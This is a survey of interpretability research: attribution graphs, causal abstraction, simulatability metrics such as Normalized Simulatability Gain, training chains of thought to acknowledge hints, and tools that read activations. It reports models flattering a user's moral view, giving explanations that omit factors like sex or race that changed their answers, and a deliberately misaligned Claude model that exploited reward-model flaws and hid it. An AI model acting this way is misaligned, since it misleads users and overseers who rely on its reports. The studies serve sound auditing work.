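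Mazur and colleagues also tested whether a graph helps with a practical task. When asked for a white stop sign, FLUX.1 often draws a red one. The team suppressed the model's "red" feature together with three others that the graph showed feeding into it. Across eight prompts of this kind, the share of images with the requested colour rose from 36.2% to 82.1%. When the team instead picked three features that tended to be active at the same time as the red one, the share was 76.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant. This method ruined the object in 21.7% of images, compared with 13.8% when the team used the graph.

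The effect of an intervention on a replacement model may also poorly predict its effect on the whole system. Mao and colleagues removed ten features from the circuit for extracting facts, with attention fixed, and compared the effect on the probability of the model's chosen next token with the effect of removing random features. The difference was 0.70 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen and 0.22 for the 8-billion-parameter one, so the smaller model seemed to depend more on its circuit. They then switched off a larger set of features for extracting and reading facts while the complete memory system ran. The smaller model's recall fell only from 83.8% to 79.4%, but the larger model's fell from 90.0% to 24.0%. The two tests used different sets of features, which may explain part of the reversal.

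### Causal abstraction

The Texas experiment is an instance of a more general test called causal abstraction. A simple model passes if every intervention on it has the same effect as the matching intervention on the original network.

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two and then adds the third. Her simple model computes $S = a + b$ and then $S + c$. She finds the activations that seem to hold $S$ and runs the network on two inputs, (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6). She then copies those activations from the second run into the first. In the simple model, this changes $S$ from 3 to 9, so the network's answer should change from 6 to 12. If the network still answers 6, either she has the wrong activations or the network doesn't work that way.

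To write the condition down, let $H_i$ be the simple model after intervention $i$, and let $N_{\omega(i)}$ be the network after the matching intervention $\omega(i)$. A map $\tau$ translates the network's output into the terms of the simple model. For every input $x$ and every intervention $i$,

$$\tau\left(N_{\omega(i)}(x)\right) = H_i(x)$$

This resembles Simmons's condition for a simulated coin toss, with interventions added. Nobody can test every case in a large network, so researchers report the share of tested interventions that give the predicted answer.

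For the Dallas question, the simple model goes from city to state to capital. It correctly predicts that replacing the Texas feature with the California feature changes the answer to "Sacramento". But this could also happen if the Texas feature means something closer to "about to say Austin" and the California feature means "about to say Sacramento". Further swaps can separate these possibilities. If the features represent states, the same swap in a question about the state's largest city should change the answer from Houston to Los Angeles.

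Šekrst and Geld raise this kind of doubt about another experiment, in which researchers changed a model's choices by editing an internal state about which numbers earned a reward. The state might have been a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards a certain output, and the edit would have had the same effect in each case.

### When several circuits fit

Critics object that many different circuits can produce the same behaviour, so finding one that fits doesn't show that the model uses it. A cross-layer transcoder, for example, can produce the same behaviour as the original network while skipping a step that the network takes.

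Suppose the first layer of a network turns "Dallas" into "Texas", and the second turns "Texas" into "Austin". A transcoder could represent this with a Dallas feature that writes "Texas" and a Texas feature that writes "Austin". But a cross-layer transcoder could also use a single Dallas feature that writes "Texas" into the output of the first layer and "Austin" into the output of the second. Both versions reconstruct both layers perfectly. The second version has one active feature instead of two, so training favors it, and its attribution graph has an arrow straight from Dallas to Austin.

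*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this problem in a small network of true/false operations whose real circuit the researchers knew. The transcoder represented multi-step circuits as sums of one-step circuits, yet still matched the network's behaviour. Commonly used penalties on the number of active features favoured this. Preliminary evidence also comes from real language models, where ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

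The best reply is to intervene on the original at the point where the candidate circuits disagree. In the Dallas example, they make these predictions:

| Change to the original network | Two-step circuit | One-step circuit |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Austin" | "Austin" |
| Remove "Dallas" from the input | Not "Austin" | Not "Austin" |
| Remove "Texas" after the first layer | Not "Austin" | "Austin" |

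Only the last change distinguishes the two circuits. If the original model stops outputting "Austin", the one-step circuit is wrong, even though it reproduced every output on ordinary prompts.

More than one explanation can fit the results of interventions, especially if researchers have too much freedom in matching the network to the simple model. If $\tau$ and $\omega$ can be arbitrarily complex, the translation can perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network. For example, a translation that includes a table of cities and their states could make a network that represents only cities appear to have a Texas variable. Researchers can reduce this risk by allowing only simple translations, such as reading a variable from a single direction in the activations, and by fixing the translation before they test it on new prompts.

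Some of the remaining explanations may be compatible. "It adds three numbers" and "it adds the first two, then the third" can both be true of the same network, because the second is just more detailed. If two explanations give the same predictions for every change to the network that someone cares about, that person can use either one. The choice matters when they give different predictions for a situation nobody has tested.

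### Is a replacement model judged only by behaviour?

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued that replacement models have a more basic weakness. Their paper is mainly about a newer tool that describes activations in English, but they first examine the Dallas experiment. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A cross-layer transcoder counts as faithful if its outputs match the original's.
2. Two mechanisms that give the same outputs in every test therefore count as equally faithful, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the original.
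3. So matching outputs can support only those conclusions about the original that behaviour can distinguish.

A replacement model has been compared to a model organism in biology. In both cases, a researcher studies a manageable substitute and draws conclusions about another system, assuming the two are similar and often not testing whether they are.

The argument's first step is a little too simple, because a transcoder has to approximate the output of each MLP block, not just the network's final answer. A surrogate that got the right answer in a completely different way would usually fail. But the one-step Dallas circuit matches the output of every block and still gets the path wrong. A narrower version of the argument therefore holds, because agreement at the points where researchers compare the two networks doesn't establish what happens between them.

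Šekrst and Geld also partly answer their own argument. In the Dallas experiment, the Texas and California features came from the transcoder, but the answer "Sacramento" came from the original Claude. If the transcoder had misrepresented the original's computation, the predicted effects would tend not to appear. They conclude that intervention reduces the problem without removing it, because researchers still pick the features to change from the transcoder's list.

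The strength of an intervention also affects what it can show. To fix the colour of stop signs, Mazur and colleagues multiplied the activations of their chosen features by −80, which produces negative values that the network never produces by itself. Their success shows that the features can control the output, but it is weaker evidence about what the features normally do. Removing a feature's ordinary contribution is a milder change, so the correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 are probably better evidence that attribution graphs capture a real part of the original's computation. With correlations of that size, many individual arrows could still be wrong.

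Checking each arrow takes a lot of work. Šekrst and Geld point out that the Dallas graph took a great deal of human effort and covers only one prompt, while people use production models billions of times a day. A developer who wants to rely on a graph will have to choose which arrows to test, starting with those the prediction depends on.

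## Whether a model's explanation helps another model predict it

An attribution graph takes a lot of work to build and check, but a language model will explain its own answer in a few sentences when asked. The explanation may have little to do with what produced the answer, and nobody has a list of the true reasons to compare it with. But an accurate explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases, and researchers can test whether the explanation helps.

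In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether an employee was likely to leave her company soon. She had a bachelor's degree, a badly paid entry-level job in sales, and at most two years at the company. Both models answered yes. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the strongest reason, while Claude stressed low pay and a junior position for someone of her age and education. The researchers then changed her profile to a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 changed its answer to no and Claude still answered yes, as a reader of their explanations might have guessed. Five other language models, acting as simulators, all predicted both new answers correctly from each model's own explanation. When the researchers swapped the two explanations, all five got both answers wrong.

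### From one question to the next

*Simulatability* is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs with the help of its explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test this. In forward simulation, the observer sees an input and the explanation, and predicts the model's output for that input. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees the input, output and explanation, and predicts the output for a changed input.

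In forward simulation, explanations tend to reveal the answer. If an explanation ends "so this patient is at high risk", the simulator can copy the output without learning how the target decides. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) corrects its scores for such leaks. Counterfactual simulation mostly avoids the problem, because the simulator already knows the first answer and has to predict the target's answer to a changed input.

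Chen, Zhong and colleagues developed the counterfactual form for language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2024, first released in 2023). Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* describes the reader's expectations as a function $h_e$, which gives the output the reader expects for each new input $x'$ after reading explanation $e$, or the symbol $\bot$ if the explanation offers no basis for a prediction. The explanation's *precision* is how often those expectations are correct:

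$$\text{precision} = P\big(h_e(x') = M(x') \,\big|\, h_e(x') \neq \bot\big)$$

where $M(x')$ is the model's real output. Its *generality* is how varied the inputs are for which the reader can make a prediction. "All birds can fly" is very general and not very precise, whereas "eagles have strong wings" says nothing about most other birds.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models on multi-step factual questions and on judging the quality of responses. The models' explanations had low precision, and precision did not correlate with how plausible an explanation seemed. Training a model to give explanations that people like therefore needn't make its behaviour easier to predict.

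A precise explanation also doesn't have to describe sensible behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical model that refuses a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". This is a foolish policy, but an accurate explanation of it from the model would let an auditor predict when the model would refuse a harmless request or accept a dangerous one.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

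Precision doesn't show that the explanation made the difference, since the observer might have predicted just as well without it. Mayne and colleagues therefore have each simulator predict twice. Both times it sees the first question, the target's answer to it and the second question, but it sees the explanation only once. The *Normalized Simulatability Gain* (NSG) applies the earlier formula for gain over a baseline, with the simulator's accuracy without the explanation as the baseline:

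$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise a simulator's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the NSG is $0.06/0.20 = 0.30$, meaning they cut its error rate by 30%. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative NSG means the explanations lowered accuracy. The score becomes unstable when the simulator is already nearly perfect without explanations. Going from 98% to 99% gives an NSG of 0.50, although the simulator gets only one more question in a hundred right.

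The study covers 18 targets and 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Three datasets are medical, three concern employees, incomes and bank customers, and the last consists of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each question has two possible answers.

Except in the dilemmas, the second question in each pair comes from a real record that differs from the first in at most two features. Mayne and colleagues avoided invented changes because these can produce impossible cases, such as a woman in her thirties whose menopause began after 40. They also avoided large changes, because the simulator would then need more information than the target's reasoning provides. In an example they take from Chen and colleagues, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, based on a comparison of their weights. To predict the same model's answer on whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar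 bill, a simulator would need the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

On average, explanations helped with all 18 targets, and the NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. These are five of them, including the lowest and the highest:

| Target | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
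| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Larger Qwen models gave more useful explanations, but the closed models showed no clear trend with size, and a small Gemma model did best. More reasoning before the answer helped little or not at all. For the Qwen models, the short explanations written for users were more useful to simulators than the full chain of thought, which was about five times as long.

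Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because a target may answer the same question differently on another run. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a simulator that always predicted the target's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured NSG was about 35% for both, so most of the shortfall has other causes.

### Explanations from other models help almost as much

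An explanation could raise the score even if it described nothing specific to the target. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Target family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
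| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. But other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the gain doesn't depend on anything only the target could report. Perhaps different models weigh the facts similarly, so an explanation of one is roughly true of another. Or any sensible discussion of the case may improve the simulator's predictions.

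The simulators' mistakes provide some support for the second possibility. Without an explanation, they too often predicted that a small change in the question would change the answer. The last two columns below show how often they predicted a change when the target's answer stayed the same.

| Simulator | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | False changes without | False changes with |
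|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 17.2% | 11.8% |

For every simulator, false changes fell by more than overall accuracy rose, so accuracy rose by less than the average, if at all, on the questions where the target did change its answer. The explanations helped most with predicting that the answer would stay the same. This is useful, but users usually care more about what would make the target behave differently. An easy control would be to tell the simulator only how often the target changes its answer, with no explanation, and see how much of the gain remains.

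The table also shows that better simulators gained less. Dividing the gains by the room for improvement reduces the difference but doesn't remove it, since the NSG is about a third for the first three simulators and a little under a quarter for the last two.

### Explanations that misled every simulator

The gain varied widely by subject. Across all targets, the NSG was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. For some models, including every Gemma 3 model, explanations of their moral choices made the simulators' predictions worse. The NSG for Gemma 3 12B was −30.4%.

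In one dilemma, a self-driving car has lost its brakes. It can continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that both options cost four lives and that "maintaining the current trajectory" is generally better than swerving into people. The researchers then swapped the men and the women and changed nothing else. Under the stated principle, the car should still have continued, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same, after appealing to a "principle of not taking active measures". Both models picked the option in which the men died in both versions, and neither gave sex as a reason in its explanation.

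Each target answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be chance, though that is less likely when two models reverse in the same direction. The test also can't check a model's claim that it chose at random. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 said it had picked an option arbitrarily because it had to choose. Checking this would require asking it the same question many times.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five simulators make the wrong prediction after reading it. Across the ten models for which they report this rate, it ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen, with GPT-5.2 at 7.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 6.4%. The term is a bit too strong, because the definition doesn't require any simulator to have been right before reading the explanation. Some of these cases may just be hard questions on which the explanation didn't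 help.

An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married executive earned more than $50,000 and gave her occupation as the main reason. When the researchers made her Black and divorced, it predicted that she earned less, though its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Across the income questions, however, changing a person's race, sex or age didn't make a highly misleading explanation more likely, but changing their education or occupation did. In the breast cancer questions, a change in radiation therapy made such an explanation 1.83 times as likely. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have trouble describing how they use complicated evidence, and are not systematically hiding social bias.

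### People gained more confidence than accuracy

If explanations are meant for people, it matters whether people can use them as well as language models can. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested both people and language models with yes/no questions that require some general knowledge. Each follow-up question changed the original in one of seven ways. A language model wrote some of them with few restrictions, and others made a specific edit, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact.

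Twenty-eight people predicted GPT-4's answers to the follow-ups. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of about 15 correct predictions out of 700 that might be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Reading an explanation may therefore make people more confident in their predictions without making those predictions much more accurate.

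The participants' comments help explain the small gain. Participants predicted well when the explanation stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up. When the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't discussed, it gave them no basis for a prediction. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to give up a correct guess. One participant noted that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and inferred that it would call police work dangerous.

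Language models acting as judges seemed to benefit far more than people did. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger judge's by about 15. But people had to guess every time, while the judges could decline to predict when the information seemed insufficient. Without explanations, the weaker judge's accuracy on one set of questions was 40.5%, worse than coin-flipping, so refusals to guess presumably count as failures. Part of the improvement may therefore come from guessing more often.

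The judges were also poor substitutes for people. They agreed with the participants' yes/no predictions only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations, compared with about half for random answers. A high score from a model judge is therefore weak evidence that a person would find the explanation useful.

Before they saw an explanation, the judges tended to assume that GPT-4 would repeat its first answer. Explanations usually weakened this tendency, especially when the first answer was wrong. Mayne and colleagues' simulators tended to assume instead that the answer would change, so an explanation can correct a simulator in either direction. How much it helps depends partly on how badly the simulator guesses without it.

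### Training a model to be predictable from its reasoning

If researchers can score explanations by how well they support prediction, they can also train models to earn a higher score. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with models' chains of thought. For questions with planted hints, their method works roughly like this:

1. Add a hint to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. The counterfactual is the same question without the hint.
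2. Run the target on both versions.
3. Show a simulator the hinted question with the target's reasoning and answer, and have it predict the target's answer to the version without the hint.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the target rewrite its reasoning to acknowledge the hint's influence. Allow up to ten attempts, until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Train the target to make the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely. Repeat for several rounds.

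The target can still follow the hint, as long as its reasoning shows whether it did. In one example, a woman has eaten the last donut, which her husband was saving for breakfast, and the user says they don't think this was morally unacceptable. Before training, the target agreed with the user without acknowledging in its reasoning that the user's opinion had affected the answer. After training, it still agreed, but in its reasoning it argued that eating the donut was wrong and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

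Hase and Potts score the simulator on hinted questions by

$$\sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$$

Recall is the share of hint-influenced answers that the simulator identifies, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies as uninfluenced. A simulator that attributes every answer to the hint scores poorly because its specificity is zero. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, training raised recall from 12% to 87% and kept false alarms below 3%. At 12% recall, the score can't exceed 0.35 even with no false alarms. The score rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets, and the paper's headline figure is 35 points.

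The gain on ordinary questions was only about two points. For these, a language model wrote the counterfactuals, which were related questions that might ask for the least likely outcome instead of the most likely one. Hase and Potts kept only those on which the target and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer, so the simulator couldn't succeed by answering for itself. They also measured how well it could predict from the target's first answer without the reasoning. This comparison shows that part of the gain didn't come from better reasoning. On two of the four datasets, the simulator improved because the target's answers had become more consistent. On the other two, the advantage from reading the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and 3 on the other.

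Hints are easier to report than ordinary reasons because the researchers know which sentence they planted, the target can name it, and the rewriting step specifies what the target should say. The low rate of false alarms is good evidence that the model didn't simply learn to claim it was influenced whenever a prompt contained a hint. The training also worked on new kinds of hint. But for hints against an answer, such as a fake programming comment marking an option as incorrect, it raised the score only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for hints in favour. Training on hints also didn't improve predictions on ordinary questions, and training on ordinary questions didn't improve predictions on questions with hints. The model seems to have learned to report certain influences rather than to explain its answers accurately in general.

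*Would this change your answer?* tested explanations of a wider range of behaviour and got a less encouraging result. Five simulators, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and predicted how the target would respond to changed versions of it. Explanations from models that had not been trained to describe what would change their behaviour did not improve the predictions. Explanations from models with that training helped weak simulators but hurt strong ones. The trained models made specific, confident claims that were often wrong, and strong simulators predicted better from the transcript alone. The paper suggests that its result may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the kind of task was different.

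### Simulators that skip the explanation

The most serious criticism of these tests is that the simulator may be solving the task itself instead of simulating the target. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied this shortcut in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using text classifiers as targets. For example, one classifier assigned professions to short biographies, and another decided whether film reviews were positive. The simulators were language models with up to 15 billion parameters. They saw examples of the target's predictions, often with explanations, and then predicted how it would classify new texts.

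Poché and colleagues chose the new texts so that the target labeled half of them correctly and half incorrectly. A simulator that always gave the correct label would therefore score only 0.5.

They then removed the examples and the explanations. The simulator saw only a description of the task, the names of the classes and the text to classify, so it had no information about this particular target. It still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Even if it had matched all of the target's correct answers, it must also have matched at least 40% of its errors, because

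$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$$

So the simulator was classifying the text itself, not just giving the official label, and it often made the same mistake as the target, perhaps because some texts are ambiguous or have doubtful labels. Stich and Nichols would expect this when two systems have similar mechanisms, and it's fine for someone who only wants a prediction. But an evaluation that attributed that 0.7 to the explanations would be badly wrong.

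Other results fit the same account. On one set of film reviews, the simulators' answers matched the correct labels almost 100% of the time whatever else was in the prompt, so they must have missed nearly all of the target's errors. In another test, two methods described the concepts used to classify people as dentists. One listed words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while the other listed "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against being a dentist. Simulators scored 0.712 on average with either method.

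Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the target generally lowered the score. Explanations made the clearest difference on a difficult task with overlapping emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator had more trouble answering for itself. Poché and colleagues say these results don't prove that simulators ignore explanations. On average, explanations helped three of the four simulators a little.

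An earlier protocol hid the class names to block the shortcut. The simulator has to choose between labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1", and can work out what they mean only from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can score well under this protocol just by revealing the class names. They tested a fake explanation that consists only of the predicted class's name. If the target labels a biography "Class_0", the explanation is "surgeon". This doesn't explain why the target chose that class, but it tells the simulator what "Class_0" means, and the simulator can then classify the texts itself. The fake explanation scored higher than every real concept-based method. Removing class names from the explanations wouldn't fully fix the problem, because words like "scalpel" would reveal the class almost as well.

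These experiments used fairly small simulators that didn't reason before answering, and the explanations came from tools or other models instead of the target. More capable simulators might make better use of explanations, and they would also be better at solving the task.

### What subtracting the baseline leaves unsolved

Normalized Simulatability Gain removes the most obvious effect of the shortcut. A simulator that ignores the explanation and solves the second question itself scores the same with and without the explanation, so its gain is zero. Mayne and colleagues' choice of tasks also helps. On the six datasets with known answers, the targets averaged between 39% and 67% correct, so even a perfect solver would be a poor simulator of them. They also left the answer names visible and gave the simulator the target's first answer in both conditions, so an explanation can't raise the gain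 by leaking either one.

However, a gain of zero can mean that the explanation contained nothing useful or that the simulator didn't use it. A positive gain is also ambiguous. An explanation of a heart diagnosis may show a weak simulator which symptoms matter, and the simulator may then match the target's answers more often because it has become better at diagnosis. This would be another form of the shortcut, which subtracting the baseline doesn't remove. Comparing the target's explanations with those of other models helps, and in that comparison the target's own explanations had an advantage of only a few points.

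The instructions can also affect the baseline. Mayne and colleagues told their simulators that the target's reasoning might differ from their own and that they should imitate it. If such an instruction lowers accuracy mainly when there is no explanation to follow, it makes the explanations seem more useful than they are.

The choice of second questions matters at least as much. The NSG fell as Mayne and colleagues allowed more features to change. When they used written questions about social stereotypes instead of tables of patients and employees, it was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. Free-text answers are harder still, because the observer can't name a single expected answer. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) has the observer infer a set of possible outputs and checks whether the real one is among them.

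Poché and colleagues recommend five safeguards:

- Include extra cases in which the target was wrong.
- Add a deliberately empty explanation that leaks the labels, and distrust any ranking that puts it first.
- Use several simulators, report each one's results separately, and give more weight to the more capable ones.
- Repeat the test enough times to get stable estimates, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance.
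- Choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't solve from what it already knows.

The other experiments also suggest replacing the target's explanation with another model's explanation of the same answer, as Mayne and colleagues did. They suggest reporting results separately for the questions on which the target changed its answer, because a simulator can improve a lot overall by learning to expect no change.

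## Whether reading a model's activations helps another model predict it

A model may not report everything that affected its answer, so some researchers read its activations instead and translate them into words. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, did this for individual neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. They tested each description by checking whether a simulator could use it to predict the neuron's activity:

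1. GPT-4 reads some text along with the neuron's activation on each word, and writes a short description of what activates the neuron.
2. GPT-4 then sees only the description and some new text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each word on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Suppose a neuron responds to trees. On the words "The old oak fell", its real activations are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 1, 9 and 0. The correlation between them is 0.95. Predictions of 0, 0, 4 and 1 would score 1, because correlation ignores scale. Ablation scoring, which takes more compute, replaces the real activations in the network with the simulated ones and measures how much the network's output changes. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) points out that the simulated values must also have the right scale for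 this check.

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and only about one in 300 had a description that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons weren't very interesting. A more basic limitation is that the descriptions cover which text activates a neuron, but not what the neuron then does. A neuron that activates on full stops might be preparing the model to write a capital letter, or counting sentences. A simulator could predict the neuron's activity perfectly without being any better at predicting what the model will write.

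Researchers still use the 2023 score. *NeuronScope* (2026) applies it to neurons that respond to several unrelated things. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) applies it to features, which have largely replaced neurons as the unit of study, and finds that most of the variation in scores comes from choices about how to produce and test the descriptions. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

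### Three tools for reading activations

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few features from a fixed list learned during training. The features get their names the same way a transcoder's do. The list can be incomplete, and a concept that isn't on it won't appear in the output.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as part of its prompt and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions and exercises in predicting nearby words. They then tested the oracles on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It often gives wrong answers, and its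 training did not teach it to indicate uncertainty.

A natural-language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first, the verbalizer $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a few paragraphs of English, and the second, the reconstructor $R$, tries to recover the activation from those paragraphs alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained both to minimise

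$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(V(h))\|^2$$

This method is close to the 2023 one, but it describes a whole activation instead of one neuron and uses the simulator's error to improve the descriptions. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The descriptions often contain false details, such as a quotation that appears nowhere in the text, but they are more reliable about general themes.

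Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the natural-language autoencoder to AI agents investigating a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned. This version had learned to exploit known flaws in the models that score responses during training, and to hide that it did so. Agents with the natural-language autoencoder could discover the underlying cause of the misalignment without access to the training data, but sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

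### Finding unexpected behaviour and its causes

In both of these tests, researchers had planted the behaviour that the tools were meant to find. *Would this change your answer?*, published in August 2026, tested all three tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. Karvonen led both this study and the work on activation oracles, and his three co-authors all worked on natural-language autoencoders, so the negative result comes from people who helped to build two of the tools.

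The team's system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), works in four steps:

1. The target answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and looks for an unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes/no question that defines the behaviour, and another model uses this question to count how often it occurs.
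3. Opus edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and compares the two rates. It usually tries 10 to 15 edits.
4. A judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies `max` by a random fraction, rounds down, and adds `min`. With the values 10 and 2, the rounded number is between 0 and 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma usually went through these steps correctly and then concluded that the result was between 2 and 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When Opus renamed the parameters to `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake in one of 30.

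Other names had effects in between:

| Parameter names | Share of answers with the error |
|---|---|
| `max`, `min` | 87% |
| `upper`, `lower` | 57% |
| `range`, `offset` | 20% |
| `a`, `min` | 17% |
| `multiplier`, `offset` | 10% |
| `max`, `offset` | 7% |
| `a`, `b` | 3% |

So the error depends mainly on a pair of names that suggests the two ends of a range. The rest of the script made no difference, since Gemma got the function wrong 93% of the time when shown only the function. Opus also rejected the idea that Gemma was avoiding criticism of the user's code, because the error persisted when the prompt asked for bugs. But asking for bugs cut the error rate to 43%, so the names may not fully explain the error.

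Another case resembles that of the shoppers who preferred the right-hand garment and denied that position had affected them. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. With the show at the end of the list, Qwen picked it in only four of 30 answers.

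### The tools did not improve predictions

The team turned these experiments into a prediction test. A predictor receives the target's conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. It gives the probability that the claim is true. The team based the true claims on edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points and the false ones on edits that had changed it by at most 15. The false claims are plausible, because Opus had considered each hypothesis worth testing.

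The main measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which Sam and colleagues also used for QueRE. Here it measures how often the predictor rates a true claim above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. If the predictor gives two true claims probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and two false claims 0.7 and 0.3, the true claim has the higher probability in three of the four possible pairs of a true and a false claim, so the AUROC is 0.75.

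One predictor worked from the conversation alone. Others could also use one of the tools up to five times per claim. These are the scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B:

| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
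| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor do better than it did with the conversation alone, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the target, including when Qwen reasoned in writing before it answered. Allowing more tool calls didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool. The tools also didn't help on the full set of 4,433 claims, from which the team had kept only those with a concrete cause, a reproducible result and a single change to the prompt.

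The tools' output did affect the predictors' answers. The natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's yes/no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than 80% of these changes were to predicting no effect. Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. The tool mostly made Opus more likely to reject any claim, without making it better at telling true claims from false ones.

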